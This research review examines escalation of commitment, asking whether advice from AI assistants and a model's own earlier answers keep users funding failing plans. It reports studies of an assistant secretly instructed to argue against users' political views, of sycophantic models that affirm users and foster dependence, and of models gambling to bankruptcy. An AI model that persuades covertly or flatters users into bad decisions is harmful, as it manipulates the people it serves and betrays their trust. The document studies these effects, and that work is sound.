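In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several ways of reducing escalation. They found that people escalated less if they expected to answer for how they reached a decision, and tended to escalate more if they expected to answer for how it turned out. In theory, managers judged by results have a reason to gamble on a recovery, while managers judged by their reasoning can defend a decision to withdraw. But when later researchers followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible, they found no effect of either kind of accountability. A second attempt with a stronger manipulation and more participants also found no effect.

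Another approach is to hand the decision to someone else. Staw's original experiment included a simple test of this. Students who took over a predecessor's failing choice gave it much less money than students who had made the choice themselves, but the gap was smaller or undetectable in the replications. Thomas Schultze and Stefan Schulz-Hardt studied the question again in *Does Change of Responsibility Reduce Escalating Commitment?* (2022). *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's online catalogue of replications, classes their result as mixed.

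According to the preference account, a handover might fail if the new manager likes the plan as much as the old manager did and so keeps funding it. The same would apply if the shop owner showed a business partner only the assistant's optimistic summary before asking for a second opinion. The partner would have no past decision to defend but would still think each customer brought in $120 of profit.

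*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports experiments in which senior executives showed a strong tendency to stay committed to failing new products. Giving them better information did not greatly reduce this tendency, and neither did asking them to set their own rule at launch for when to withdraw.

The trouble may lie in how people interpret information. In other experiments on failing investments, people who had started a project judged the evidence they found in a way that favoured investing again, and this bias partly accounted for their extra investment. They did not search mainly for supportive evidence. For an owner with a stake in the advertising, a table of campaign results might therefore help less than a plain statement that every campaign has lost money.

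A stopping rule can also be based on the original mistake. Before the first campaign, the shop owner might have promised to stop if winning a customer cost more than the profit from that customer. With the profit wrongly estimated at $120, the rule would have allowed every campaign, since each new customer cost $70. A limit on total borrowing would have worked better because it does not depend on the profit figure.

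### When the first choice came from an adviser

Someone who follows an assistant's recommendation falls between Staw's two groups, because they decided to follow the plan but did not devise it. If people escalate to justify their own decisions, they should escalate less when they can blame the adviser. For example, an owner who thinks "the software told me to" could abandon the advertising without feeling foolish.

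The prediction changes if the owner has come to see the plan as their own. This may happen because an assistant often asks about the user's goals, offers several options and refines the one the user picks. The shop owner also supplied the $120 figure, chose to spend the money and signed for the loan. An owner who sees the plan this way has as much to defend as Staw's students, and perhaps more, because abandoning the plan would also mean admitting that they were wrong to trust the assistant.

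If preference is what matters, being able to blame the adviser should make little difference. An adviser who gives good reasons for a plan makes the user like it, and the user may then keep investing without feeling responsible for the idea. Staw's students were given only a predecessor's decision, whereas an assistant can argue for a plan, answer objections and give more reasons whenever the user asks.

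People can also feel bound by what somebody else has invested. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Christopher Olivola in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because another person had put time, effort and money into it. They doubt that this explains their own null result, since their participants favoured the successful division. But Olivola's experiment suggests that people can still find a plan hard to abandon when they blame someone else for it.

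Lee, Keil and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Goal Source in Escalation of Commitment*, say that earlier work on goals and escalation examined how difficult and specific the goals were but neglected where they came from. To test the effect of advice directly, researchers could give people the same failing plan and vary whether they had chosen it, accepted it from an adviser or inherited it. Asking people how much they like the plan before they see its results would help separate preference from self-justification.

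A more basic difference between the escalation experiments and the shop is that Staw's students could see their division had failed, while the shop owner believes the campaigns succeeded. The owner is therefore more like the participants who had chosen a division and learned that it had done well. In the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, those participants gave their division more money than any other group did.

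## Experiments on people advised by AI

AI advice can change what people decide, but the size of the effect varies widely between experiments. These experiments test how receiving a recommendation affects whether people commit to it. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that follows people from an AI's first recommendation, through bad results, to a series of larger investments. The closest studies each cover part of that sequence.

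### When a computer makes the first choice

In one of these studies, *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, participants played simplified poker against a computer for real money. A hand in the second and third experiments went as follows.

1. The player had 150 points to invest and could see both sides' cards, along with three of the five shared cards.
2. Someone decided whether to pay 50 points to reveal the fourth shared card. In a third of the hands this was the player. In the rest it was one of two computer "advisors". One decided at random, and the other paid only if the player was more likely to win or tie than to lose.
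3. If the hand continued, the player chose between keeping the remaining 100 points and betting them on the last card. A win paid 300 points.

If we ignore rare ties, betting is worthwhile when 300 × (1 − p) is more than 100, where p is the chance of losing, so the player should continue whenever p is below two-thirds. The fourth card could improve or worsen the odds, so it was good or bad news about the first investment.

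At the same odds, players were most likely to continue if they had made the first choice themselves, less likely if the careful computer had made it, and least likely if the random one had. The pattern remained after controlling for whether players had said beforehand that they would play the hand. This supports self-justification over the idea that people like what they choose, though one yes-or-no answer is a rough measure of liking.

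Players bet too often on bad hands they had started themselves and gave up too many good hands a computer had started. If the same holds for advice, a user who feels little responsibility for a plan may find it easier to abandon the plan, even when it is working.

In the third experiment, half of the players saw their results framed as losses from a starting balance instead of gains from zero. They continued more often than the other players, mainly in hands that a computer had started. Someone who can blame a computer for the first choice may therefore still persist once they see themselves as losing money.

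An assistant has to persuade, unlike the computers in this game, which made decisions without giving reasons. *The impact of biased information and corresponding meta-information on escalating commitment* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) studied persuasion by human experts. Participants put more into a failing project when experts recommended continuing, and less when they recommended withdrawing. Warning participants that the experts might be biased reduced the effect, but even participants who knew for certain that the experts wanted to manipulate them could not ignore the advice completely. After the first campaign, the shop's assistant plays the same role as these experts.

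Research with AI as the adviser has barely begun. *The Role of AI Agents for De-Escalating Commitment in Digital Innovation Projects* (Marx, Ampel and Lazarine, 2021) called the question understudied and proposed a randomised experiment, but did not report one. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* cites one study of how algorithmic advice affects escalation, a 2025 conference paper by von Weinrich, Schmidt and Flatten.

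### A decision that advice did not change

The charity experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* used real money. About 420 of its 572 participants decided how much of the £97 prize to donate. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, to discuss it with another participant, or not to discuss it.

Donations averaged £25.80 after a conversation with the AI, £28.30 after a conversation with a person, and £30.40 without advice. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the estimates are imprecise and are compatible with the AI lowering the average donation by as much as £10 or raising it by about £1.

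Participants rated the AI as more trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing, by about 0.9 standard deviations each. But the AI mostly went along with what people already wanted, affirming their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Everyone who received advice had first named a provisional amount, and that amount accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in what they finally gave.

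The AI also adjusted its own recommendation. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

A single session like this could easily miss lock-in. Participants talked with the AI for about four minutes, and the money was a prize they might never win. They made one decision and never had to respond to bad results. The shop owner's decision to spend the first $2,000 might also have seemed unaffected by advice if the owner had already planned to spend it, but much of the assistant's influence came only after the results arrived.

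Other studies suggest that people act on AI advice. Leib and colleagues ran an experiment with real money in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a person or an AI. In a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, many people said they had followed an AI's advice on personal matters.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

If small nudges added up, several weeks of them could influence people more than one conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with registered voters from three American states. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to an assistant built by the researchers. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

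For eight weeks, one group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant over the same period, and one of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
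|---|---|---|
| Median length of the argument | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift could be zero. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect.

Part of the explanation is that the subject seldom came up. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to encourage talk about the economy. But adjusting for people who never received an argument raised the estimated effect only to 0.068 standard deviations. People with the most openings in their earlier conversations received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions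 did not change more.

The open conversation may also have had a larger effect because participants gave their opinions immediately afterwards. Velez and colleagues separately analysed people whose conversations had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey. The covert assistant's effect was larger in this group, at 0.099 standard deviations, but still less than a third of the open conversation's. These people were not a random subset, so the comparison is only suggestive.

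The results are evidence against any account of lock-in in which small nudges add up. The shop is different because the owner spends money acting on the advice between conversations, which nobody in the experiment had to do. The covert assistant also argued against what people believed, whereas the shop's assistant tells the owner what they hope to hear.

A business consultation is closer to the open conversation, because both give sustained attention to one subject. Each person had only one such conversation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effects of several would add up. A smaller test on the same platform suggests that some of the influence can last. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that had hidden instructions either to favour social media or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and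 a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

### Advice that agrees with the user

People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. Agreement seems to arouse less suspicion. In the charity experiment, people who found an adviser more sycophantic tended to find it less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisers.

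Myra Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of such agreement in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They were also more willing to use the model again.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* criticises another part of this work, the comparison of AI and human replies. Most of the human replies came from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative, so the comparison may exaggerate how much more sycophantic models are. The criticism does not undermine the finding about how flattery affects people. The charity experiment avoided the Reddit problem by giving human and AI advisers the same task, and it also found the AI more sycophantic.

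Changing course in a personal conflict can mean admitting a mistake, as it can with a failing business plan. Cheng and colleagues' results are therefore some of the most direct evidence that AI advice can strengthen a commitment. But their study measured what people intended to do about a relationship, so the effect on someone losing money could be larger or smaller.

These results are compatible with the unchanged donations. Advice that agrees with a person's plan may make them more committed to it without changing the plan. An experiment that measures only how far people move from their first choice would record no effect. To detect the added commitment, researchers would have to give people a reason to change their minds after the conversation and see who does.

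### When a model helps people let go

AI can also make people less influenced by sunk costs, the money they have already spent. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation, tested this bias and others in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a randomised study of 3,793 British and American adults. Participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and that a library then offered a better room for free. Some were told they had paid a non-refundable $300 for the hotel, and others that they had paid a $30 deposit and still owed $270.

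Without AI, the share who kept the hotel was 29 percentage points higher after the larger payment than after the smaller one. The gap fell to 16 points among people who had to send a message to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash before answering. It did not fall significantly when using the model was optional, or when the model only asked questions to encourage reflection.

The 29-point difference probably overstates the sunk-cost effect, because the two versions also differ in how much more the hotel would cost. Someone who had paid $300 could use it at no further cost, while someone who had paid the deposit would have to pay another $270. A person who simply preferred the hotel would have a good reason to keep it only in the first case.

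Dropouts make the improvement less certain. In the group without AI, 94% of those who started finished, compared with only 70% in the group that had to use it. BIT calculates that, under worst-case assumptions, this difference in dropout rates could greatly reduce or reverse the effect. The choices were also hypothetical.

The model also reduced the opposite mistake, abandoning a good plan after one bad result. Participants imagined being a taxi driver who takes a route with an 11% chance of arriving late instead of one with a 15% chance. An unlucky delay raised the share who would switch to the worse route by 32 percentage points without AI, but by only 10 with the model.

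In another scenario, the model made a bias worse. Researchers added an unattractive magazine subscription to make a more expensive one look like a bargain. This moved about 10% of people away from the cheapest option without AI and about 30% with the model. The model identified the trick but still recommended the expensive subscription.

Any benefit also disappeared once participants no longer had AI help. When they later decided without AI whether to see a badly reviewed film, having already bought a ticket affected people who had used the model about as much as those who had not. In the hotel scenario, the model had played no part in the original booking, whereas the shop's assistant has its own earlier advice in its context.

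Early advice does not necessarily make people rigid, however. *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice* (Joaquin, 2023) found that algorithmic advice given before people's first decision reduced their tendency to react too little to new information when making financial decisions.

### Relying on advice repeatedly

Early advice can still change how much people think for themselves. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice* reports two laboratory experiments in which teams that received algorithmic advice earlier adopted it more readily and made better predictions, but put less effort into working out together how the problem worked. That may do little harm while the advice is good, but a team that understands the problem less well is less prepared to notice when the advice is wrong.

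Mistakes can also persist after the AI stops giving advice. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images of tissue in a simulated medical task with help from a biased AI, and went on to make the same kind of error when they worked alone. In the hotel study, better reasoning did not carry over to a later question, but that question was about a different situation.

People rarely adopt advice completely. In a forecasting game with 69 participants, described in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) found that people who received recommendations from two AI systems gave their own first estimate about a third of the weight in their final answer. That might not be enough to protect the shop owner. Suppose the owner correctly estimated the profit per customer at $45, but two assistants estimated it at $120. Weighting the three figures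 equally gives $95, so advertising at $70 per customer would still look profitable.

A visible failure might make people stop listening. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people to imagine buying air tickets, a jacket and shares, with a bad outcome each time. People who had followed wrong advice were much less willing to use the source again than people who had rejected advice that proved right. This is unsurprising, since only the first group had received wrong advice. The study did not find that people punished an AI more than a human expert for a wrong recommendation. In the shop owner's case, the failure looks like a success, so the owner has less reason to leave either kind of adviser.

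Even people who are doing badly may refuse help from an algorithm. *Fostering the adoption of robo-advisors* reports a three-week trading experiment on the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning investments too early and hold losing ones too long. Participants traded freely in the first week and with an algorithm's help in the second, then chose whether to keep the help in the third. Only a minority kept it, and the worst performers were the least likely to do so. People were more willing to accept an algorithm that traded for them if they could override its choices.

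### The missing experiment

A direct test of lock-in would need to follow people for several weeks while they invest real money. It could work like this:

1. Each participant earns some money and uses it to run a small simulated business with help from an AI assistant. The researchers randomly assign a first recommendation based on either a correct profit figure or a mistaken one.
2. Before seeing any results, participants say how much they like the plan and how confident they are in it.
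3. A week later, participants receive results. Some results show that the plan is failing, and others show that it is working.
4. Participants discuss the results with an assistant and decide how much more to invest. The researchers set no fixed amount, so the stakes can grow.
5. The process repeats for several more sessions.

The researchers could randomly assign participants a second time after the first results arrive. Some would continue the same conversation, some would start a new one without the assistant's earlier replies, and others would decide alone. If people in new conversations abandoned a failing plan more often than those who continued the old one, the earlier replies would be part of what kept people invested. If participants deciding alone also kept investing, their commitment would not depend on the assistant advising each decision.

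Including plans that deserve more money would show whether participants decide better or just quit more often. The analysis should include everyone who received a recommendation, whether or not they followed it, because people who accept advice may already differ from those who reject it.

Dhanda and colleagues' responsibility effect was about 0.4 standard deviations. A simple comparison would need about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large, or about 400 per group for an effect half that size. Detecting differences in how groups respond to bad news would take more people.

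Participants should risk only money they earn in the study, up to a fixed limit. They should receive the same payment for attending each session whether they continue the business or close it. Otherwise, those who lose the most might leave early, and the experiment would miss some of the people it was designed to study.

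## Do models escalate? Investment and sunk-cost tests

A language model deciding alone usually cuts funding for a plan that is clearly failing, even if it chose the plan itself. Models persist more in some other settings, such as when they play a character with a stake in the plan or work through a task step by step. Most of these tests help show whether a model keeps relying on a mistaken premise and whether it uses contrary evidence. One set of gambling experiments also helps show whether the stakes rise.

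### Staw's task, given to a model

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger gave Staw's investment task to o4-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, and ran 6,500 trials across four studies. In the first study, the model played the company's financial executive, as Staw's students had. When it made the first choice itself, it was also told that its job depended on sound judgement.

After bad results, the model gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million if it had chosen that division itself and $5.18 million if it had not. After good results, the averages were $14.41 million and $14.19 million, respectively. Staw's students had given $13.07 million to failing divisions they had chosen, whereas the model never gave one more than $8 million in 500 trials. Responsibility slightly reduced the model's spending after a failure, the opposite of what self-justification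 theory predicts.

Staw's experiment may have been in the model's training data, and the prompt kept the original dates of 1967 and 1972, which could have made the experiment recognizable. But the model would have escalated if it had reproduced Staw's result. It may instead have learned the lesson that textbooks draw from that result.

The second study is closer to the shop example because the model only gave advice. A vice-president who had made the first investment proposed either reinvesting in the same division or moving the money to the other one. When the division had failed, the model backed reinvestment in none of 500 trials. But it backed reinvestment in only 5.6% of trials when the division had recovered, so it may have opposed the proposal regardless of the division's results.

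The model reportedly supported the other proposal, to move money out of the division, in 85.8% of trials when the division was recovering but in only 12.6% when it was failing. That would be bad advice in both cases. However, the table labels all four figures as support for escalation, so some may count support for the original division rather than for the vice-president's plan. The study is therefore weak evidence that the model gives good investment advice.

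### Two models, and an executive under pressure

In the third study, two models exchanged three rounds of messages about a division that had done badly. When they were peers making a joint decision, they escalated in 249 of 251 runs (99.2%). When one model had the final say and the other only advised, the rate was 46.2%.

Barkett and colleagues conclude that discussion between models may amplify bias. However, they ran no discussions about a division that had done well, so the peers might have backed the first choice regardless of its results. It is also unclear how much money the models moved. The paper gives 48.7% as the average share for the consumer division, but the averages it lists for the two groups, 46.2% and 99.2%, would combine to about 73%. Both figures are identical to the escalation rates, which suggests a mistake in the table.

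In the fourth study, the model played a finance executive who had championed one division for more than two decades. That division was declining while its rival gained momentum. The executive had stock options tied to the declining division and an insecure job, was going through a divorce, and had a child's college tuition to pay. The model gave the declining division 68.95% of a $50 million budget on average, and at least 60% in nearly every run.

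This shows that a prompt can get o4-mini to fund a failing division, but not that past commitment was the reason. The stock options gave the executive a personal financial motive, and the prompt described a leader "confronting sunk costs". The researchers compared the result with an even split instead of running the same task without the pressures. They would have needed to remove the pressures one at a time to find out which one mattered.

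The 2,000 trials also provide less information than responses from 2,000 people would, since people would have brought different experiences to the decision. The trials repeated one prompt, which shows how consistently a model answers it. According to the reported percentiles, at least a quarter of the runs gave exactly 64.61% and at least another quarter gave exactly 83.60%.

A model playing a character may also do what it expects that character to do, without having the same tendency in ordinary use. An assistant advising a shop owner is not playing an executive with stock options and a divorce. The owner might describe similar pressures, but the study did not test whether hearing about a user's troubles has the same effect on a model as playing a troubled executive.

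### A test that found no sunk-cost effect

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested whether mentioning an earlier investment makes gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, more willing to continue a project. Bose varied whether the prompt named the experiment, whether the scenario was a textbook one or newly invented, and whether an added sentence described the model as agreeable or sceptical.

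None of the twelve conditions produced a sunk-cost effect. The difference was zero in nine of them and at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three. Bose puts the usual human effect at about 35 points, but that figure comes from earlier research, not from people who read the same prompts.

In a version of Solomon Asch's famous conformity test, the same model copied a group's obviously wrong answer 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, but never under an ordinary prompt. Naming the sunk-cost experiment had no such effect.

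The crucial limitation is that Bose's prompts stated outright that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A model could answer correctly by following that statement, so past spending had little chance to affect the answer. The shop's assistant receives only the two figures, $70 and $45, and has to work out what they mean.

Other evidence also suggests that models handle textbook sunk-cost questions well. Bose cites a study by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible effects in eight models. In BIT's hotel experiment, consulting a model made people less influenced by what they had already paid.

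### Agents on a dead-end path

An agent looking for information has to notice for itself when a line of inquiry is failing. Xiao and Yu (2026) tested this in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, using 200 small collections of documents about fictional people and organisations.

One question asked which organisation the curator of the "Norwick Trials" had founded. The correct path led through a delegation to the curator, Dagny Hollman, and then to Cobalt Laboratories. Another path led through the organising committee to a different person and company, and never reached the answer.

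1. The researchers put ten earlier searches into the agent's context. In one condition, the searches followed the dead end. In another, they were about unrelated people and organisations, with the same structure and nearly the same length.
2. The agent continued the investigation, with up to 12 further searches or document readings.
3. The researchers counted a change of strategy if at least one search returned mostly documents from the right path.

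Without any earlier searches, every model switched to the right path in every case analysed. The table shows how often each model switched after each of the two kinds of history.

| Model | Unrelated history | Dead-end history | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0% | 23.5% | 63.5 (55.3 to 70.1) |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 (12.4 to 23.4) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 (10.3 to 20.6) |
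| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 (4.4 to 12.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 (4.0 to 12.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 (3.3 to 11.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 (2.1 to 9.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 (0.9 to 7.2) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 (−1.9 to 1.9) |

Because the histories were about equally long, context length alone cannot explain the drops. Most models still found the right path in more than 90% of cases, but newer or more expensive models did not always do better. For example, Opus 5 did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5.

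Xiao and Yu call this a sunk-cost test, but the earlier searches did not use up any of the agent's 12 actions, so it had invested nothing. Unlike the unrelated history, the dead-end history also contained leads, and an agent told to continue where it left off may just follow the latest one. Qwen3-Next's results fit this explanation, since its rate fell sharply after only two dead-end searches.

In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu described the same searches either as the agent's own or as another assistant's, which made no detectable difference. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) had measured escalation with this kind of contrast, attributing a past decision either to the model or to someone else. By that measure, Xiao and Yu's agents did not escalate, even though a dead-end history kept many of them from changing course.

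Past failures in an agent's context can also harm its performance. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) inserted failed actions and their error messages into the context of agents doing simulated household tasks. The agents then succeeded less often, and the longer context did not fully explain the decline. Inserting the errors artificially helped separate their effect from that of task difficulty, which causes both more errors and more failures.

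Another of Xiao and Yu's experiments resembles the case of the shop owner's mistaken profit figure. The user suggested a wrong answer, admitted being unsure and asked the agent to check. Accuracy fell by 42 to 44 points for the two GPT-5.6 models and by 34 for Qwen3-Next, with no detectable drop for Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

The agents went wrong at different stages. GPT-5.6 Luna's searches found documents supporting the right answer in 76% of trials without a suggestion from the user, but in only 20.5% when the user suggested a wrong answer. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened such documents, but in 45% of the trials where it opened them, it still gave the user's wrong answer. Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading answer raised accuracy by 23 to 40 points in four models, but lowered MiniMax's by 10.5. So a model that readily abandons a failing approach may still defer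 to a user's mistake.

### Persistence and rising stakes in games

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models in a fishing game. Each player tried to fill nets with one kind of animal, such as crabs. On every turn the game offered different amounts of each kind, and switching to another kind emptied the net. Sudden changes in the amounts offered often made switching worthwhile anyway.

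The researchers calculated how much better switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. A perfect player would score zero, and a positive score means staying too long. The score accounts for the real value of a partly filled net, which brings the player closer to finishing.

| Player | Persistence score | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 38.95 |
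| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.08 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.67 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Fewer than people |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never switched in 30 of its 40 games, and switched only once in each of the other 10. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, switched too readily and filled the fewest nets of any player with a reported total. Gemini and Qwen3 had persistence scores close to people's, but Qwen3 filled fewer nets. This may be because it picked the best replacement 90% of the time, compared with 95% for people.

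A model may stay too long for reasons other than past effort. In the paper's main experiment, on discovering potion recipes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time, although it found the right ingredients only 7% of the time. It had no partly filled net to lose in that experiment, so a tendency to repeat choices could also explain staying too long in the fishing game.

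Unlike these tests, *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) let models raise the amount at risk. It used a simulated slot machine on which players lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet. Six older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, started with $100 and could stop at any time. When bets were fixed at $10, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of games. When models could bet between $5 and $100, their bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%.

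A follow-up with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, helped explain the difference. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games when the bet was fixed at $70, in 5% when it chose one amount up to $70 and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose a new amount up to $70 every round. Part of this gap arose because the model played fewer rounds with a fixed bet, usually stopping after its first loss.

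In a related investment game, asking models to set their own goals had a similar effect, raising the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models openly raised their targets during 25% to 37% of those games. A shop owner might likewise first hope to recover the cost of a test and later hope to double the business, and each new target can justify a larger campaign.

These experiments are the most direct evidence here that a model can raise the stakes itself. But the models were small or old by late-2026 standards, and they were placing bets rather than advising someone who could refuse. Telling the models to maximise expected value also narrowed the gap between fixed and variable betting.

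### Do the results conflict?

Models may ignore sunk costs when a prompt states a plan's prospects but persist when they have to work out for themselves that the plan is failing, which would reconcile these findings. Bose's prompts supplied the conclusion, and Staw's task supplied years of results for both divisions. Xiao and Yu's agents had only a record of their searches, with no indication that the searches were failing.

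The explanation is incomplete. The two peers in the investment study also had information showing that the division had done badly, yet they escalated almost every time. Differences between models could also account for some of the contrast, since neither o4-mini nor gpt-oss-120B was tested in the search, fishing or gambling experiments.

A more serious problem is that recognising failure may not be enough. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. At each step, they asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation whether the latest result was useful, so that the question would not influence the agent. When the tool kept failing, every model whose judgements they recorded called the results useless at least 97% of the time.

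Most agents kept searching anyway. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped and answered on only one of 284 questions. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 of them right. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose decisions to stop partly depended on the evidence without added instructions.

More information helped surprisingly little. Zhang and colleagues told agents to stop after five useless results, but two of the four open models they tested ignored the evidence and the other two followed the rule only partly. In another condition, they showed three smaller models a running count of useless results and asked them to weigh continuing against answering, but the models still did not base their decisions on the count. Software that made answering the only option after the fifth useless result raised success on the failing tool for every model.

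Stopping in this experiment meant answering without supporting evidence, which a cautious model might reasonably avoid. When the researchers added a working backup search tool, two of the four open models switched to it after the first useless result, while the other two took much longer. Some models may therefore abandon a failing approach more readily when they have a working alternative.

So a model may persist with a failing plan for at least two reasons. It may not recognise that the plan is going badly, or it may recognise this and not act on it. The shop's assistant has the first problem. Even a model unaffected by past spending would recommend the next campaign if it counted $120 of profit per customer, so good scores on sunk-cost tests offer little protection against a wrong figure.

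### Separating sunk costs from mistakes

Researchers could test the proposed explanation by giving the same models several versions of the shop owner's request for advice about the $30,000 campaign:

1. The first version says that each customer costs $70 to win and brings in $45 of profit, so the campaign will lose money.
2. The second gives the two figures without the conclusion.
3. The third gives only invoices and sales records, from which the model has to calculate both figures.

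In each version, the owner would already have lost money on advertising in half of the requests and would be planning a first campaign in the other half. The new campaign's prospects would be identical. If the explanation is right, past losses should make no difference in the first version but should make models more likely to recommend the campaign in the others. If models recommend it more often in the third version whether or not the owner has lost money, they are misreading the records, and sunk costs do not explain the increase.

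The researchers could also ask the model, in a separate copy of each conversation, whether the campaign would make money, as Zhang and colleagues did with search results. If the model predicts a loss but still recommends borrowing, its advice contradicts its own prediction. Some requests should describe profitable campaigns, to detect a model that rejects every proposal. Testing many businesses would reveal more than repeating one prompt thousands of times.

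A final comparison would keep the figures and past losses the same but add the assistant's own earlier praise for the advertising to half the conversations. Any difference between the two halves would come from the model's previous advice, which can influence its next answer even when nobody has spent anything.

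## How a model's earlier answers steer its later ones

A language model can stick to its earlier advice even though it has no reputation to protect. Its earlier replies are part of its context, so they influence what it writes next, as the user's messages do. Experiments have found this influence on single answers, error rates and repeated actions. The strength of the influence varies widely between models, and it does not always make a model agree with its earlier answers. This evidence is relevant to two steps in the shop's story, in which the assistant keeps relying on its premise and leaves contrary evidence unused.

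### Why no motive is needed

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. It learned to do this largely from text written by people, and a person who has just called a test a success usually continues as if it were one. When the shop owner asks about the bank loan, a reply that builds on the assistant's earlier verdict is therefore a more natural continuation than one that contradicts it.

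*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models may make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier ones, because they continue the patterns they find there. The same tendency lets them learn a task from a few worked examples in the context.

### How one answer shifts the next

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Marcus Armstrong measured the effect of a single word in 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. The models had from about 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each played an adult answering an opinion survey of six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes and politicians.

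One pair of questions was "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question, then measured how strongly the model leaned toward "Yes" on the second. The measure was the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "Yes" divided by the probability of "No". The *coupling* between the two questions is the difference that the first answer makes:

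coupling = (log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes") − (log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No")

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of calling chess mainly a hobby after calling it a sport, and a 50% chance after denying that it is a sport. The log-odds are −0.85 and 0, so the coupling is −0.85. A first "Yes" makes a second "Yes" less likely when the coupling is negative and more likely when it is positive.

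In 21 of the 22 models, changing the first answer moved the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. The exception was Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models, with an average shift of 71 points. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, the shift was still 12 points.

An earlier answer often pushed the later one in the opposite direction. Of the 19 models that developers had trained to follow instructions, 15 had a positive coupling in fewer than half of the pairs. The meaning of the questions can explain some negative couplings, such as the one between sports and hobbies, but not all of them. On the same questions, one version of Qwen3-4B had a positive coupling in 12% of pairs when it played a survey respondent and in 81% when its instructions called it a helpful assistant. An earlier answer therefore steers a model without necessarily making it consistent, so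 a model that has praised the shop's advertising might become more or less likely to praise it again.

### A shared direction inside the model

A model represents each token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which researchers can treat as the coordinates of a point. For each question, Armstrong took the point for an inserted "Yes" and subtracted the point for a "No" in the same place. The result is an arrow from "No" to "Yes", called the question's *commitment direction*. Armstrong averaged these arrows over many questions to get one shared direction for each model.

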